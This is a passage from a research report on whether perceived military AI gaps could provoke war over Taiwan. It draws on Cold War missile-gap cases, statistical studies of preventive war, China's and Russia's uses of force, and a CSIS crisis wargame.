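| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast of Soviet ICBM numbers for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Analysts saw that the Soviets were still testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed they would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge and used a supercooled fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

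Some analysts noticed that the evidence was thin. The CIA's Roland Inlow reckoned that a large Soviet missile force would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any sign of them. But American spy planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union, and their flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Air Force generals concluded that the search was missing things. In that August's intelligence estimate, the Air Force forecast 700 missiles by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200. Parkinson and Potter write that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes served the short-term interests of individual services.

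Evidence from satellites and a spy ended the argument over the missile gap. The first usable satellite photographs arrived in August 1960. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel working for the CIA and the British, told them that the gap was a hoax. The main US estimate that June still put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 50 to 100. In a memorandum of 6 September, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the CIA called that figure probably too high. Two weeks later a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut it to between 10 and 25, although the Air Force still estimated about 50. The new estimate also put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Europe.

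While the belief lasted, Khrushchev twice threatened the Western position in Berlin, deep inside East Germany, where American, British and French troops held the western half of the city. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept new terms, then let the deadline lapse when NATO stayed united. He set another deadline in June 1961, and President Kennedy called up about 150,000 reservists.

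This is the best evidence in the three cases that a perceived American lag encourages coercion. Khrushchev made harsher demands in the same years that Americans thought they were behind. But he knew he had few long-range missiles, so he was relying on American fear. He also had a reason unrelated to missiles to press over Berlin, because East Germans were leaving through the city in huge numbers until the East German government built the Wall in August 1961. In the bargaining model, a government that overrates its rival is likely to concede too much, but Washington conceded little over Berlin and spent heavily on missiles instead.

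Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that the missile gap was in America's favour. McNamara said so to reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the Soviets were ahead. Officials then had to decide whether to tell Khrushchev they knew he was bluffing. According to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare, telling him might provoke a Soviet rush to catch up and would reveal how good American intelligence had become.

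On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States had 600 heavy bombers able to reach the Soviet Union. Even after a Soviet surprise attack, he said, American forces could do at least as much damage as Moscow could by striking first. *Time* printed long extracts. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, he recalled that Kennedy had read the speech in advance. The speech was meant to convince Moscow that Washington would meet any threat to Berlin and to persuade the European allies to strengthen their conventional forces.

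Gilpatric revealed a conclusion but did not mention the satellites behind it, much as Holmes advises navies to do with their weapons. It is hard to tell whether the speech deterred anyone. Khrushchev had dropped his Berlin deadline four days earlier, and within a week of the speech American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in the city.

The speech may even have helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis. On this argument, Khrushchev had used his claims as a substitute for real missiles, and he needed real ones once Washington had publicly dismissed those claims. His new ICBMs were not ready, but he had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. The United States did have a large lead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence* puts the American force during the October 1962 crisis at about 600 B-52 bombers,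 700 B-47 bombers and 170 ICBMs. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers that summer.

Khrushchev had other motives too. He wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in 1961, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric described the missiles in Cuba as an important tactical step that would complicate matters in NATO and Berlin, not a major strategic move. The speech probably made Khrushchev's weakness more humiliating, but he would have been weak without it, and American spending was making the imbalance worse. The Air Force first asked for several thousand Minuteman missiles, the new American ICBM, and the administration settled on 1,000. The mistaken belief that America was behind had helped to put the Soviet Union behind, and Khrushchev took his greatest risk after the Americans had stopped believing in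 his lead.

### The window of vulnerability, 1976 to 1983

By the mid-1970s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, and American worries had shifted from the number of missiles to their quality. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying ICBMs that could each carry several warheads and aim them at separate targets. Two years later a panel known as Team B reviewed classified US intelligence and reached a more alarming view of Soviet aims than the CIA's analysts had. Its members and their allies argued that Moscow was seeking the ability to strike first and win a nuclear war.

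Those who warned of a "window of vulnerability" feared that the Soviet Union could use as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs to destroy about 90 percent of America's land-based missiles in their silos. The president would still have submarines and bombers, but the submarines' missiles were too inaccurate to hit the remaining Soviet silos. If the president attacked Soviet cities, Moscow would use its remaining missiles to destroy American cities, so the president might do nothing. Even if Moscow never fired, its leaders could use the threat to get their way elsewhere. Proponents expected the window to open in the early 1980s and close when new American missiles arrived later in the decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) reported that former secretary of state Henry Kissinger expected five to seven perilous years.

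Much depended on how close Soviet warheads would land to their targets. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within R metres, and half of all warheads land within D metres of the point they aim at. One warhead's chance of destroying a silo is then roughly

1 − 0.5^((R/D)²).

If R is 300 metres and D is 250 metres, each warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying its silo, and two warheads aimed at each of 1,000 silos would leave about 140 intact. If D is 400 metres instead, the chance falls to 32 percent and about 460 silos would survive. An error of 150 metres in an intelligence estimate could therefore make a partly effective attack look nearly disarming.

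American intelligence made an error of about that size. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared the American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet official who had worked on missile programmes. American analysts credited the improved missiles of the late 1970s with an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet tests had shown 350 to 400. For the first generation, a review by Team B, an outside panel, moved the American estimate from 470 metres to 400, further from the true figure of 650 to 700.

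The agencies also thought Soviet silos were several times stronger than they really were. In 1978 they projected that by 1988 as few as 17 of America's 1,000 silo-based missiles might survive an attack with two warheads per silo, while some 670 Soviet silos would survive an American attack. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force in 1991 could barely do what American intelligence had said it could do a decade earlier.

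Podvig also found no sign that Moscow wanted a first strike. Soviet leaders decided in the early 1970s to build a force that could retaliate, and they spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile launchers and early-warning radars. They had a guided warhead that would have made their missiles far more accurate, but they did not deploy it. Podvig attributes the scale of the build-up mostly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry. He has strong evidence on accuracy from test data, but his evidence on motives is weaker because a government can build survivable forces and still hope to benefit from its rival's fear.

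A presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, settled the issue in 1983 without access to any of these papers. It concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, because planners had to consider American missiles, bombers and submarines together. The Soviets could not time an attack to catch both the bombers on their runways and the missiles in their silos. The commission recommended placing the new MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had caused the alarm.

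Moscow never tried to use the window for an attack, and the American magazine's 1981 article noted that no Soviet authority had even proposed it. Some Americans nevertheless argued that the window had made Soviet leaders bolder. They pointed to Angola, where Soviet arms and Cuban troops helped one side to power in 1975 and 1976, and to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

The dates fit this claim poorly. When Cuban troops went to Angola, the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than a hundred of its new missiles, and nobody expected the window to open for several years. American reluctance to enter another distant war so soon after Vietnam is at least as good an explanation. In Afghanistan, Moscow was trying to save a communist government on its own border. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet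 leaders were surprised by the strength of the American reaction. They seem to have thought Washington would accept their security concerns as legitimate, which does not sound like a government relying on a missile advantage. The broader claim that rough nuclear equality made Moscow more confident about intervening abroad is harder to dismiss, but it does not involve an American lag.

The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* recounts that Soviet officers studied satellite photographs of the American missile fields and found the silos poorly protected and close together. The high command reasoned that missiles that could not survive an attack made little sense for retaliation, so the Americans must intend to fire first.

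### RYAN and Able Archer, 1981 to 1984

That suspicion grew as the military balance turned against Moscow. The United States was developing more accurate missiles and in 1983 announced a programme to shoot down Soviet ones. Late that year it began to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes, although the United States said the missile's range was too short to reach the city.

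The Soviet secret service, the KGB, responded with RYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". It was an effort to detect preparations for a surprise strike, and it included a computer model that compared Soviet and American power. The advisory board reported that KGB specialists fed the model military, political and economic data, chosen for what they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. They fixed American power at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it:

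| Soviet score | What the KGB took it to mean |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | The danger line, below which the KGB could not guarantee Soviet security |

According to one passage in the board's report, Moscow would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of its score in the model falling below 40. The passage's source remains secret. Attacking because of a falling score would be preventive war, but the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, had ever made war plans based on the model. It also could not tell how much the scores influenced the leaders who saw them.

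The board's account of American simulations suggests that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime aims. Soviet leaders were therefore right that they were vulnerable, but they were wrong about American intentions, since no one has produced evidence that Washington was planning such an attack.

The search for warning signs made the mistake harder to correct. In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB officers in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent what Moscow wanted. One report described a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting. These reports gave Soviet leaders more reason to worry.

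From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. According to the board, they moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and grounded other aircraft, probably to keep them ready for combat. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness. The board thought this was the right decision but that the officers involved had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

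American analysts and historians have argued since about how serious the danger was. In 1984 the intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and were mostly making propaganda. The board rejected this in 1990, writing that Washington might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". But it acknowledged that the depth of Soviet concern during the exercise was "difficult to gauge", and that the agencies had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

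*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues that RYAN was far from operational during the Able Archer exercise. A KGB research institute was still developing it, and a month before the exercise the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence branch told East German colleagues that the central decisions "have yet to be taken". The KGB and its allies agreed on a final list of 292 warning signs only in 1986. Miles traces most accounts of a near-disaster to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer and British double agent. Soviet memoirs do not mention Able Archer and describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983 as the great danger of the period. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told his East German counterpart that the Americans wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate" without starting a war.

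The two accounts rest on different evidence. The board used American intelligence and interviews with American and British officials, which could show what Soviet aircraft were doing but not what Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was thinking. Miles uses East German and Czechoslovak files because the KGB's archives are closed, but Moscow may not have told its allies everything. The alert measures are hard to explain if nobody in the Soviet armed forces was worried. But the evidence does not show that the leadership seriously considered a strike, and Andropov's remark about checkmate suggests that he feared political defeat more than a sudden attack. In Fearon's account, the prospect of such a defeat can make a declining state fight, but Andropov did not go to war.

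President Reagan wrote in his diary that November that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them, according to the National Security Archive. But the following spring Soviet forces held the most comprehensive rehearsal for nuclear war American intelligence had ever detected. The board dated the return of calm to autumn 1984, though no photograph or speech had ended the scare. By March 1985 Andropov, his successor and his defence minister had all died. Mikhail Gorbachev, who then took over, had shown little sign of sharing their fear. The KGB kept RYAN going until late 1991.

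### How far the cases apply to AI

The country with the supposed lead did not attack in any of these cases, and the United States did not attack in 1961, when it discovered that it had a real lead. The Soviet Union took the most dangerous steps when it knew or feared it was behind, sending missiles to Cuba and, in 1983, putting forces on alert. These cases give more reason to worry that a weaker state will act out of desperation than that a stronger state will exploit its lead, although the Soviet Union still stopped short of war.

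Three cases are a small sample, and all involve the same two countries. Historians also remember them because the gaps turned out to be false or the danger passed. When a gap leads to war, people remember the war instead, as with Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, so a list of famous "gaps" will make such gaps look safer than they are. Soviet motives remain partly a guess, since scholars have had to rely on one official's papers, allied archives and the memories of men with reputations to protect.

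Vagle's comparison of AI to the missile gap is encouraging in one respect, because better intelligence ended that scare within four years. But satellites could end it only because missile sites are large and fixed. The window of vulnerability is a closer match, because American analysts counted the Soviet missiles correctly but misjudged how well they worked. They did not correct their estimate of the accuracy of one of the main missiles until 1985, and the test data came out only after the Cold War. Analysts might likewise count China's data centres correctly but misjudge what Chinese commanders can do with them.

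American analysts saw that the Soviet SS-6 missile worked and wrongly assumed that Moscow would build it in large numbers. Someone who sees the PLA test an impressive AI system could make the same mistake. The PLA's commanders may have decided that the system is too awkward to use and that they should wait for the next one.

Cold War restraint may not carry over to Taiwan. Missile gaps concerned nuclear war, in which even the side that thought it was ahead expected terrible losses. In a battle around the island, a Chinese leader might hope to win without a nuclear exchange. Berlin is the nearest Cold War equivalent, but the Western powers had soldiers in the city, so any attack would have killed Americans at once.

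AI could also bring back a more persuasive version of the KGB's scoring model. The board suspected that elderly Soviet leaders, most of them trained as engineers, trusted the model because it put a number on a confusing balance of power. A modern system could explain its score and answer leaders' questions, but it might still depend on reports from officers who have learned what their superiors want to hear.

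## Case and statistical studies of when states use force

Political scientists have studied a wide range of wars and crises to learn how often states attack when they are ahead or when they expect to fall behind, which the three Cold War scares cannot show. Many of them use "window" to mean a temporary military balance. They study both windows of vulnerability, like the one Americans feared around 1980, and windows of opportunity, which are fading chances to gain something by force.

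In *Windows of Opportunity*, Richard Ned Lebow (1984) was sceptical that states go to war because they have a temporary military advantage. Governments have often let such chances pass. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany could have fought France with little to fear from the east. Germany kept the peace, then went to war nine years later, when Russia was recovering fast. Lebow's doubts apply mainly to states that are temporarily strong, and less to states that expect to become weak. In earlier research, he had found that fear of decline played a large part in several governments' decisions to risk war.

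Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, argued in his 1999 book *Causes of War* that windows, or coming shifts in relative power, are a major cause of war. The declining state wants any war to come early, while the rising state wants to delay it. In his view, the shift still makes war more likely overall because it makes a peaceful settlement harder to reach. The declining state doubts that its rival will keep a bargain later (the commitment problem) and rushes talks that need time. The rising state hides its grievances for fear of provoking an attack, so nobody tries to resolve them.

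Japan in 1941 is the clearest of his cases. Germany had overrun or pinned down the European powers with colonies in Asia, and Japan briefly had the stronger navy in the Pacific. But the United States was building a far larger fleet, and its oil embargo that July left Japan with at most two years' supply. In early September Japanese leaders gave themselves until 10 October to decide on war. They let that deadline pass, but the army's chief of staff still refused four or five more days of study. Japan's leaders seem never to have seriously discussed whether they could defeat a country with about ten times Japan's industrial power.

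The United States had its own window of opportunity from 1950 to 1954, when it more than tripled its defence spending and gained a temporary lead over the Soviet Union. American policy hardened over Berlin, Korea and Indochina as the lead grew. President Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether he had a duty to start a war at the best moment, but he did not start one. Van Evera accepted this as a failed prediction. He explained that American leaders expected to fall back only to equality with Moscow and did not think a later war was certain. On that reasoning, Chinese leaders would have much less reason to attack if they expected American AI to leave them slightly behind than if they expected it to leave them helpless.

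Van Evera chose cases with large windows and did not test whether wars are more common where windows are larger, which would have taken a huge amount of data. Leaders who want a war for other reasons may talk about windows to win over doubters, as Hitler did with his generals in 1939. Many of the windows were illusions, and Van Evera thought most preventive wars had been disasters for the states that started them, which is a reason to take false beliefs about AI as seriously as true ones.

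A shift in strength also matters only if it changes who could win. Suppose a state goes from half as strong as its rival to twice as strong. If an attacker needs less than a two-to-one advantage, the state can now conquer its rival. If an attacker needs three to one, neither side could conquer the other before or after the shift. If Admiral Paparo is right that drones could force an attacker to send twenty or more times the defender's numbers, even a large Chinese lead in AI might not give China an opportunity to conquer Taiwan.

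### What the statistics show

Lindley's *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* covers the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997. Its best estimate is that 29 percent were preventive or pre-emptive. In a pre-emptive war, a state strikes because it thinks it is about to be attacked. The other 56 or so were "revisionist", meaning that the attacker wanted to change the existing order in its favour. Fear of the future is therefore a common motive for war but probably not the usual one. Not all revisionist wars are opportunistic, since a state may fight to change a border without thinking it has a special advantage. A count of wars also leaves out the windows that passed peacefully, so it cannot show how dangerous a window is.

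Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tested the preventive motive more directly. Leaders start preventive wars because of what they expect, but most data cover only the power that states had at the time. Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model to forecast future power and used it to estimate each state's chance of winning a later war. When one state's estimated chance of winning rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the preventive account, but the model's forecasts are only a proxy for leaders' beliefs and would miss a lag that leaders perceived but that did not exist.

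A statistically clear effect can still be too small to matter much. Williams, in *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, ran a simpler test on pairs of states from 1816 to 2010, keeping only neighbours and pairs that included a major power. He measured strength with the Composite Index of National Capability, a score for each country's share of the world's material power. If A₁ and B₁ are two countries' scores this year, and A₂ and B₂ their scores next year, the shift in power between them is

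1 − (A₁ × B₂) / (A₂ × B₁),

with the fraction turned upside down if it is greater than 1. Suppose A stays at 0.20 while B rises from 0.10 to 0.11. The shift is then 0.09, close to the average of 0.08 in the data.

Williams found that military disputes were more likely to begin in the year before a larger shift in power, but that the practical difference was negligible. His test can't settle the matter because it covers only one year ahead, counts threats as well as wars, and doesn't account for which side was declining. A government that starts a dispute may also enlarge its army, so some of the shifts may result from disputes rather than cause them. The average also includes many pairs of countries with little to fight over, and a shift in power might matter far more between countries that already have a quarrel like the one over Taiwan.

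Studies of whether states attack when they are ahead may also mistake the effect of a country's size for the effect of its lead over a rival. Hegre, in *Gravitating toward War*, found that larger and more powerful countries have both more means and more reasons to fight, and that most studies of conflict between states don't properly account for size.

Daryl Press's 2005 book *Calculating Credibility* examines how leaders judge a rival in a crisis, which none of these tests shows. Press studied German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British views of Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that leaders look at the forces and interests in the current crisis and give little weight to whether the rival has backed down before. Khrushchev let his Berlin deadlines lapse, yet Western officials kept taking his threats seriously. If Press is right,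 Chinese leaders will care less about whether Washington kept its word elsewhere than about what American forces could do near Taiwan. A real lag in military AI would then be more dangerous than a damaged reputation, if Chinese leaders could see the lag.

### When China has used force

The most relevant evidence on China comes from its territorial disputes. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) counts 23 of them between 1949 and 2005. China offered concessions in 17 of these disputes and used force in six, 16 times in all. It seized less than 3 percent of the disputed land.

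Fravel attributes the timing of China's use of force in territorial disputes to changes in its bargaining power. That power depends on how much of the disputed land China holds and how well it can project military power over the whole area. A government that sees its position weakening may use force to stop the decline or to show that it will not give up its claim.

| Dispute | Uses of force | What happened beforehand |
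|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and nearby islands | 5 | Before the 1954 and 1958 crises, American support for the island grew; before the 1995–96 crisis, so did support there for independence |
| Border with India | 4 | Before the 1962 war, India set up posts in disputed areas |
| Border with Vietnam | 3 | A poor fit: China wanted to put pressure on Vietnam, a Soviet ally |
| Spratly Islands | 2 | Before 1988, rivals had occupied 15 more reefs and islands; the reasons for the 1994 seizure are unclear |
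| Paracel Islands | 1 | Before 1974, South Vietnam strengthened its claims and hired companies to look for oil |
| Border with the Soviet Union | 1 | Before 1969, Moscow doubled its infantry divisions in the region |

The crisis of 1954 shows this reasoning. In July, while Washington and Taiwan's government were openly discussing a defence treaty, Mao Zedong told the Politburo that China must find ways to "destroy the possibility" of it. In September, Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, a Taiwanese-held island just off the Chinese coast. The shelling did not prevent the treaty, which the two governments signed in December.

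Fravel also looked for opportunism and found little. China did not become more aggressive over Taiwan when the United States was busy in Iraq after 2003, and it made concessions to neighbours as weak as Burma and Kazakhstan. In 1969 it ambushed Soviet border guards while Soviet forces in the area were growing stronger.

The first reason for caution is that "decline" is a broad category. Fravel's list of moves that can weaken a rival's claim includes new troops, new roads and even elections, and in a long dispute a researcher can usually find one of these before any clash. The second is that ability mattered as well as motive. Rivals were taking islands in the Spratlys from 1970, but China's navy could not patrol that far from home, and China seized nothing there until 1988. A state may watch its position weaken for years and act only once it is able to. Better military AI could provide that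 ability even if it was not the reason for attacking.

The record also contains no case in which China could probably have taken Taiwan and chose not to. In 2008 Fravel judged that China still could not project power over the island, especially if the United States intervened. Restraint towards Kazakhstan is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a good chance to win the territory it cares about most. National Defense University's *China's Forbearance Has Limits* argues that no crisis with the United States after the Korean War became a war partly because China knew it was weaker. If that awareness restrained Beijing, a visible American lag would remove some of the restraint. The study adds that the record may not apply to Taiwan, which some Chinese see as a core interest of their country.

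Christensen, in *Windows and War*, also explains China's wars by fear of worsening trends, but he looks at China's position in the world as a whole, whereas Fravel looks at each dispute separately. A general American lead in AI could therefore, on Christensen's view, push Beijing towards war even if nothing changed around Taiwan. Fravel's view implies that the lead would do so only if it weakened China's claim to the island, for example by giving Taiwan's defenders weapons that could reliably sink a landing force.

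Events since 2005 support Fravel in part. In *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (2016), he found the same pattern in China's dispute with Japan. Beijing had kept the dispute quiet, but it escalated after Japan detained a Chinese fishing boat in 2010 and again after the Japanese government bought three of the islands in 2012. In the South China Sea, Zhang (2019) found that China had relied mostly on non-military pressure since 2007, even though its armed forces had grown much stronger. But in China Focus' *Interview with James Siebens on Taiwan and China's Strategy*, Siebens, who co-wrote a book on Chinese coercion, says that Beijing now uses its armed forces and paramilitary units more often to strengthen its position in old disputes, while presenting these moves as defensive. That looks more like opportunism, though it stops short of war.

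Trade seems to do little to prevent the use of force. A researcher speaking at the University of Pennsylvania attributed 84 percent of Chinese uses of force to unresolved territorial disputes, and found that growing trade with the other claimants had not changed how often China used force.

### Is a peaking China more dangerous?

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley use this research to forecast China's behavior. They argue that China's economic rise is ending as its workforce shrinks and its rivals join forces, and that a country near its peak is more dangerous than one that expects to keep rising. In *What Will Drive China to War?* they cite Christensen and other scholars for the view that China attacks when it worries that its enemies are closing in. An essay in *Foreign Policy* adds that wars also require false optimism, because they happen when both sides think they can win. A China that felt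 strong now and feared the future would meet both conditions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Closing Window* (2025) also argues that Beijing could gamble as its options shrink, but that deterrence combined with ways to back down could prevent it.

Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* found that Chinese leaders facing trouble at home tended to compromise over territory, which weakens the argument that economic trouble leads to war. They compromised after the 1959 revolt in Tibet, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, and the 1989 Tiananmen protests, because they needed their neighbours' help, or at least quiet borders, to restore control. Taiwan was not among the disputes they settled, however, and leaders who might give up remote border land could find it impossible to compromise over the island.

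China can go on adding ships and missiles for years after its economy peaks, so slower growth need not mean military decline. As long as the balance around Taiwan is moving in its favour, it has a reason to wait. Kavanagh, in *How China Will Squeeze, Not Seize, Taiwan*, notes that Beijing treats unification as historically inevitable and has fought little abroad, and she expects it to increase the pressure gradually. Japan had less reason to wait in 1941, because its fleet would run out of oil by a known date. American limits on chip sales are the nearest modern equivalent of the oil embargo on Japan, but a chip shortage would slow China's AI without stopping its ships.

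### Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine

Russia has gone to war with its neighbours three times since 2008, and each time it had both something to fear and an opportunity to act. In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members, but it set no date and offered no protection in the meantime. That August, after weeks of clashes, Georgian forces attacked the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and Russia invaded. Moscow had reason to fear losing Georgia to NATO. It also knew that the American army was occupied in Iraq and Afghanistan and that no country had promised to fight for Georgia.

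In February 2014 protests drove Ukraine's pro-Russian president from power, and within weeks Russia had taken Crimea, the home of its Black Sea Fleet. The timing fits fear of loss, since Moscow's influence in Kyiv had just collapsed. But Ukraine was also weak. Its new government could barely give orders, and its troops in Crimea hardly resisted. Some Americans blamed the seizure on President Obama's decision not to bomb Syria the year before. Press's research suggests that the Ukrainian army's weakness mattered more than that decision.

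Analysts disagree most about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, argues in *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) that Vladimir Putin feared Ukraine would join NATO and permanently shift the balance of power against Russia. The United States and its allies were training and arming Ukrainian forces, so an invasion would only become harder. Posen quotes a similar explanation from Avril Haines, then the American director of national intelligence. James Goldgeier and Brian Taylor (2026) reply that Ukraine was not on a path to NATO membership in 2021 or 2022, and that Putin had long wanted to control the country. *Plan Z* compares the two explanations on four points where their predictions differ, and finds the evidence hard to reconcile with a war fought mainly for security. Brewminate's *Russian Imperialism* attributes the invasion to Russian power, growing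 dictatorship and Putin's own ideas.

Posen's article is not independent proof that fear of decline causes wars, because he says he takes the theory as valid and uses it to interpret an incomplete record. His critics' best point is that Ukraine was not close to joining NATO. This does not fully refute him, because Putin may have feared Ukraine's growing army and Western ties whether or not it joined. Most likely, Putin's goal came from ambition, and Ukraine's drift to the West helped persuade him not to wait.

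Russia's misjudgment of Ukraine and of its own army probably contributed more to its 2022 invasion of Ukraine than perceived Western weakness did. Putin and his closest advisers believed that President Zelensky was unpopular and that most Ukrainians were friendly to Russia. According to CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, Russia seems to have held back its full firepower at the start because, relying on bad intelligence, it did not expect to need it. Its aircraft and ground troops worked together poorly, and it struggled to keep its forces supplied. The chaotic American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021, which some people see as a cause of the invasion, came after Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine that spring.

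In terms of the earlier inequality, p × B − C > S, Moscow greatly overestimated its chance of success (p) and may also have seen little value in waiting (S). Either could have led it to invade, so the case doesn't show whether Moscow acted from opportunism or fear. It does show that a state can attack without a technological lead over the West if it expects the West not to fight and overestimates its own army. CISAC notes that the Chinese armed forces once had similar weaknesses but have spent a decade on reforms. A Chinese leader could still overestimate the country's forces, as Putin did, if officers reported that new AI systems worked better than they did. In a Cato Institute podcast, *Strategic Empathy & the Roots of the Ukraine War*, Posen discussed whether American policy on Taiwan is giving Beijing the same motive for preventive war that he thinks Moscow had.

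### Why the data cannot measure an AI gap

No dataset of wars or disputes records a gap in AI, and few separate technology from overall power. The index used in Williams's *The Balance of Power and War* combines troop numbers, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. A country could transform its targeting software without changing its score. Williams also describes an improved measure by Carroll and Kenkel, who used machine learning to predict the chance of victory from the same components. Their measure weights the components better but still doesn't include software.

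Most of these figures are also yearly, while the gap between American and Chinese AI models is measured in months. *Saving Human Lives* (2014), a survey of how complexity science could help prevent disasters, notes that yearly indicators tend to miss the escalation just before a war. It reports that the number of news stories about conflict gave earlier warning than existing models. Such counts might help predict a crisis over Taiwan, but they would not show whether AI had caused it.

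Better records of military technology would solve only part of the problem. Biddle found that most opponents in modern land wars had similar technology, which suggests that there are few wars with a large technology gap to study. Researchers also can't tell from a list of wars whether advanced states avoided fighting because they were satisfied or because their rivals were too frightened to challenge them.

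Evidence from past wars can still help explain states' motives. Fravel lists "the development of new capabilities" for fighting over a disputed area among the acts that make a rival feel it is losing. American AI weapons built to defend Taiwan would fit that description. An American lag would instead strengthen China's position and, on Fravel's account, make Beijing more willing to wait. But his evidence comes from a time when China could not have conquered Taiwan, so it applies least well to the case American officials fear, in which AI makes an invasion look likely to succeed.

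## Wargames and experiments

A wargame can put people in a crisis that has never happened, such as one in which China has better military AI than the United States. Players usually take the roles of officials, read a briefing and choose what to do, and the organisers tell them what happens next. If the organisers assign players different briefings at random, the game is also an experiment, because a large difference in behaviour between the groups probably comes from the briefing.

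Many wargames about Taiwan simulate the fighting. *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (Heath, 2023) warns against reusing them to study deterrence or escalation. Political and military questions need such different information that one game can hardly address both well. These games also start after Beijing has decided to attack. They can help to estimate p, the chance that the attack would succeed, but they can't show whether Chinese leaders would believe that estimate or act on it.

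### A rival with unknown AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment on crisis decisions that the think tank's Futures Lab ran in early 2023. Benjamin Jensen, one of its three authors, also wrote the CSIS report on when to reveal secret weapons. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional country, Green, which had a treaty with Orange, a small state in a maritime dispute with Purple. Green and Purple each had nuclear weapons, including a second-strike force.

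CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same policy goals and facts about the military balance. One group also learned how much AI Purple used across its national security system, while the other knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it. The organisers had secretly scripted all of Purple's moves, so the crisis would get worse whatever Green did.

| Round | What Purple did | What players chose | Difference between the groups |
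|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Began a crisis with Orange | Three of 24 diplomatic, information, military and economic options | Not statistically significant |
| 2 | Hit an Orange airfield and naval base, killing as many as 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers | A military response, and which part of Purple's network to attack | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | Struck Orange and Green widely, including Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons | Another military response | Players facing unknown AI struck harder |

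Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time.

In the first round, each option had an escalation level from 1 to 6, and players facing known AI and those facing unknown AI applied about the same pressure overall. In discussion, the players facing unknown AI wanted more diplomatic contact with Purple and thought the crisis would be more stable if each side understood the other's AI. But their choices were not clearly milder. They chose the lowest level, which consisted mostly of diplomatic and intelligence activities, four times, while players facing known AI chose it ten times. They also made 60 percent of their choices at level 3, compared with 36 percent in the other group, which CSIS interprets as an attempt to probe Purple's strength. They could still have favored diplomacy, because the menu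 included strong diplomatic steps as well as mild ones. The counts are weak evidence, though, because a coin tossed 14 times would split at least as unevenly as ten to four about 18 percent of the time.

Both groups wanted more surveillance of the area, though some players feared that Purple's automated warning systems would misclassify the extra aircraft and sensors as preparations to attack. The groups decided the information was worth the risk.

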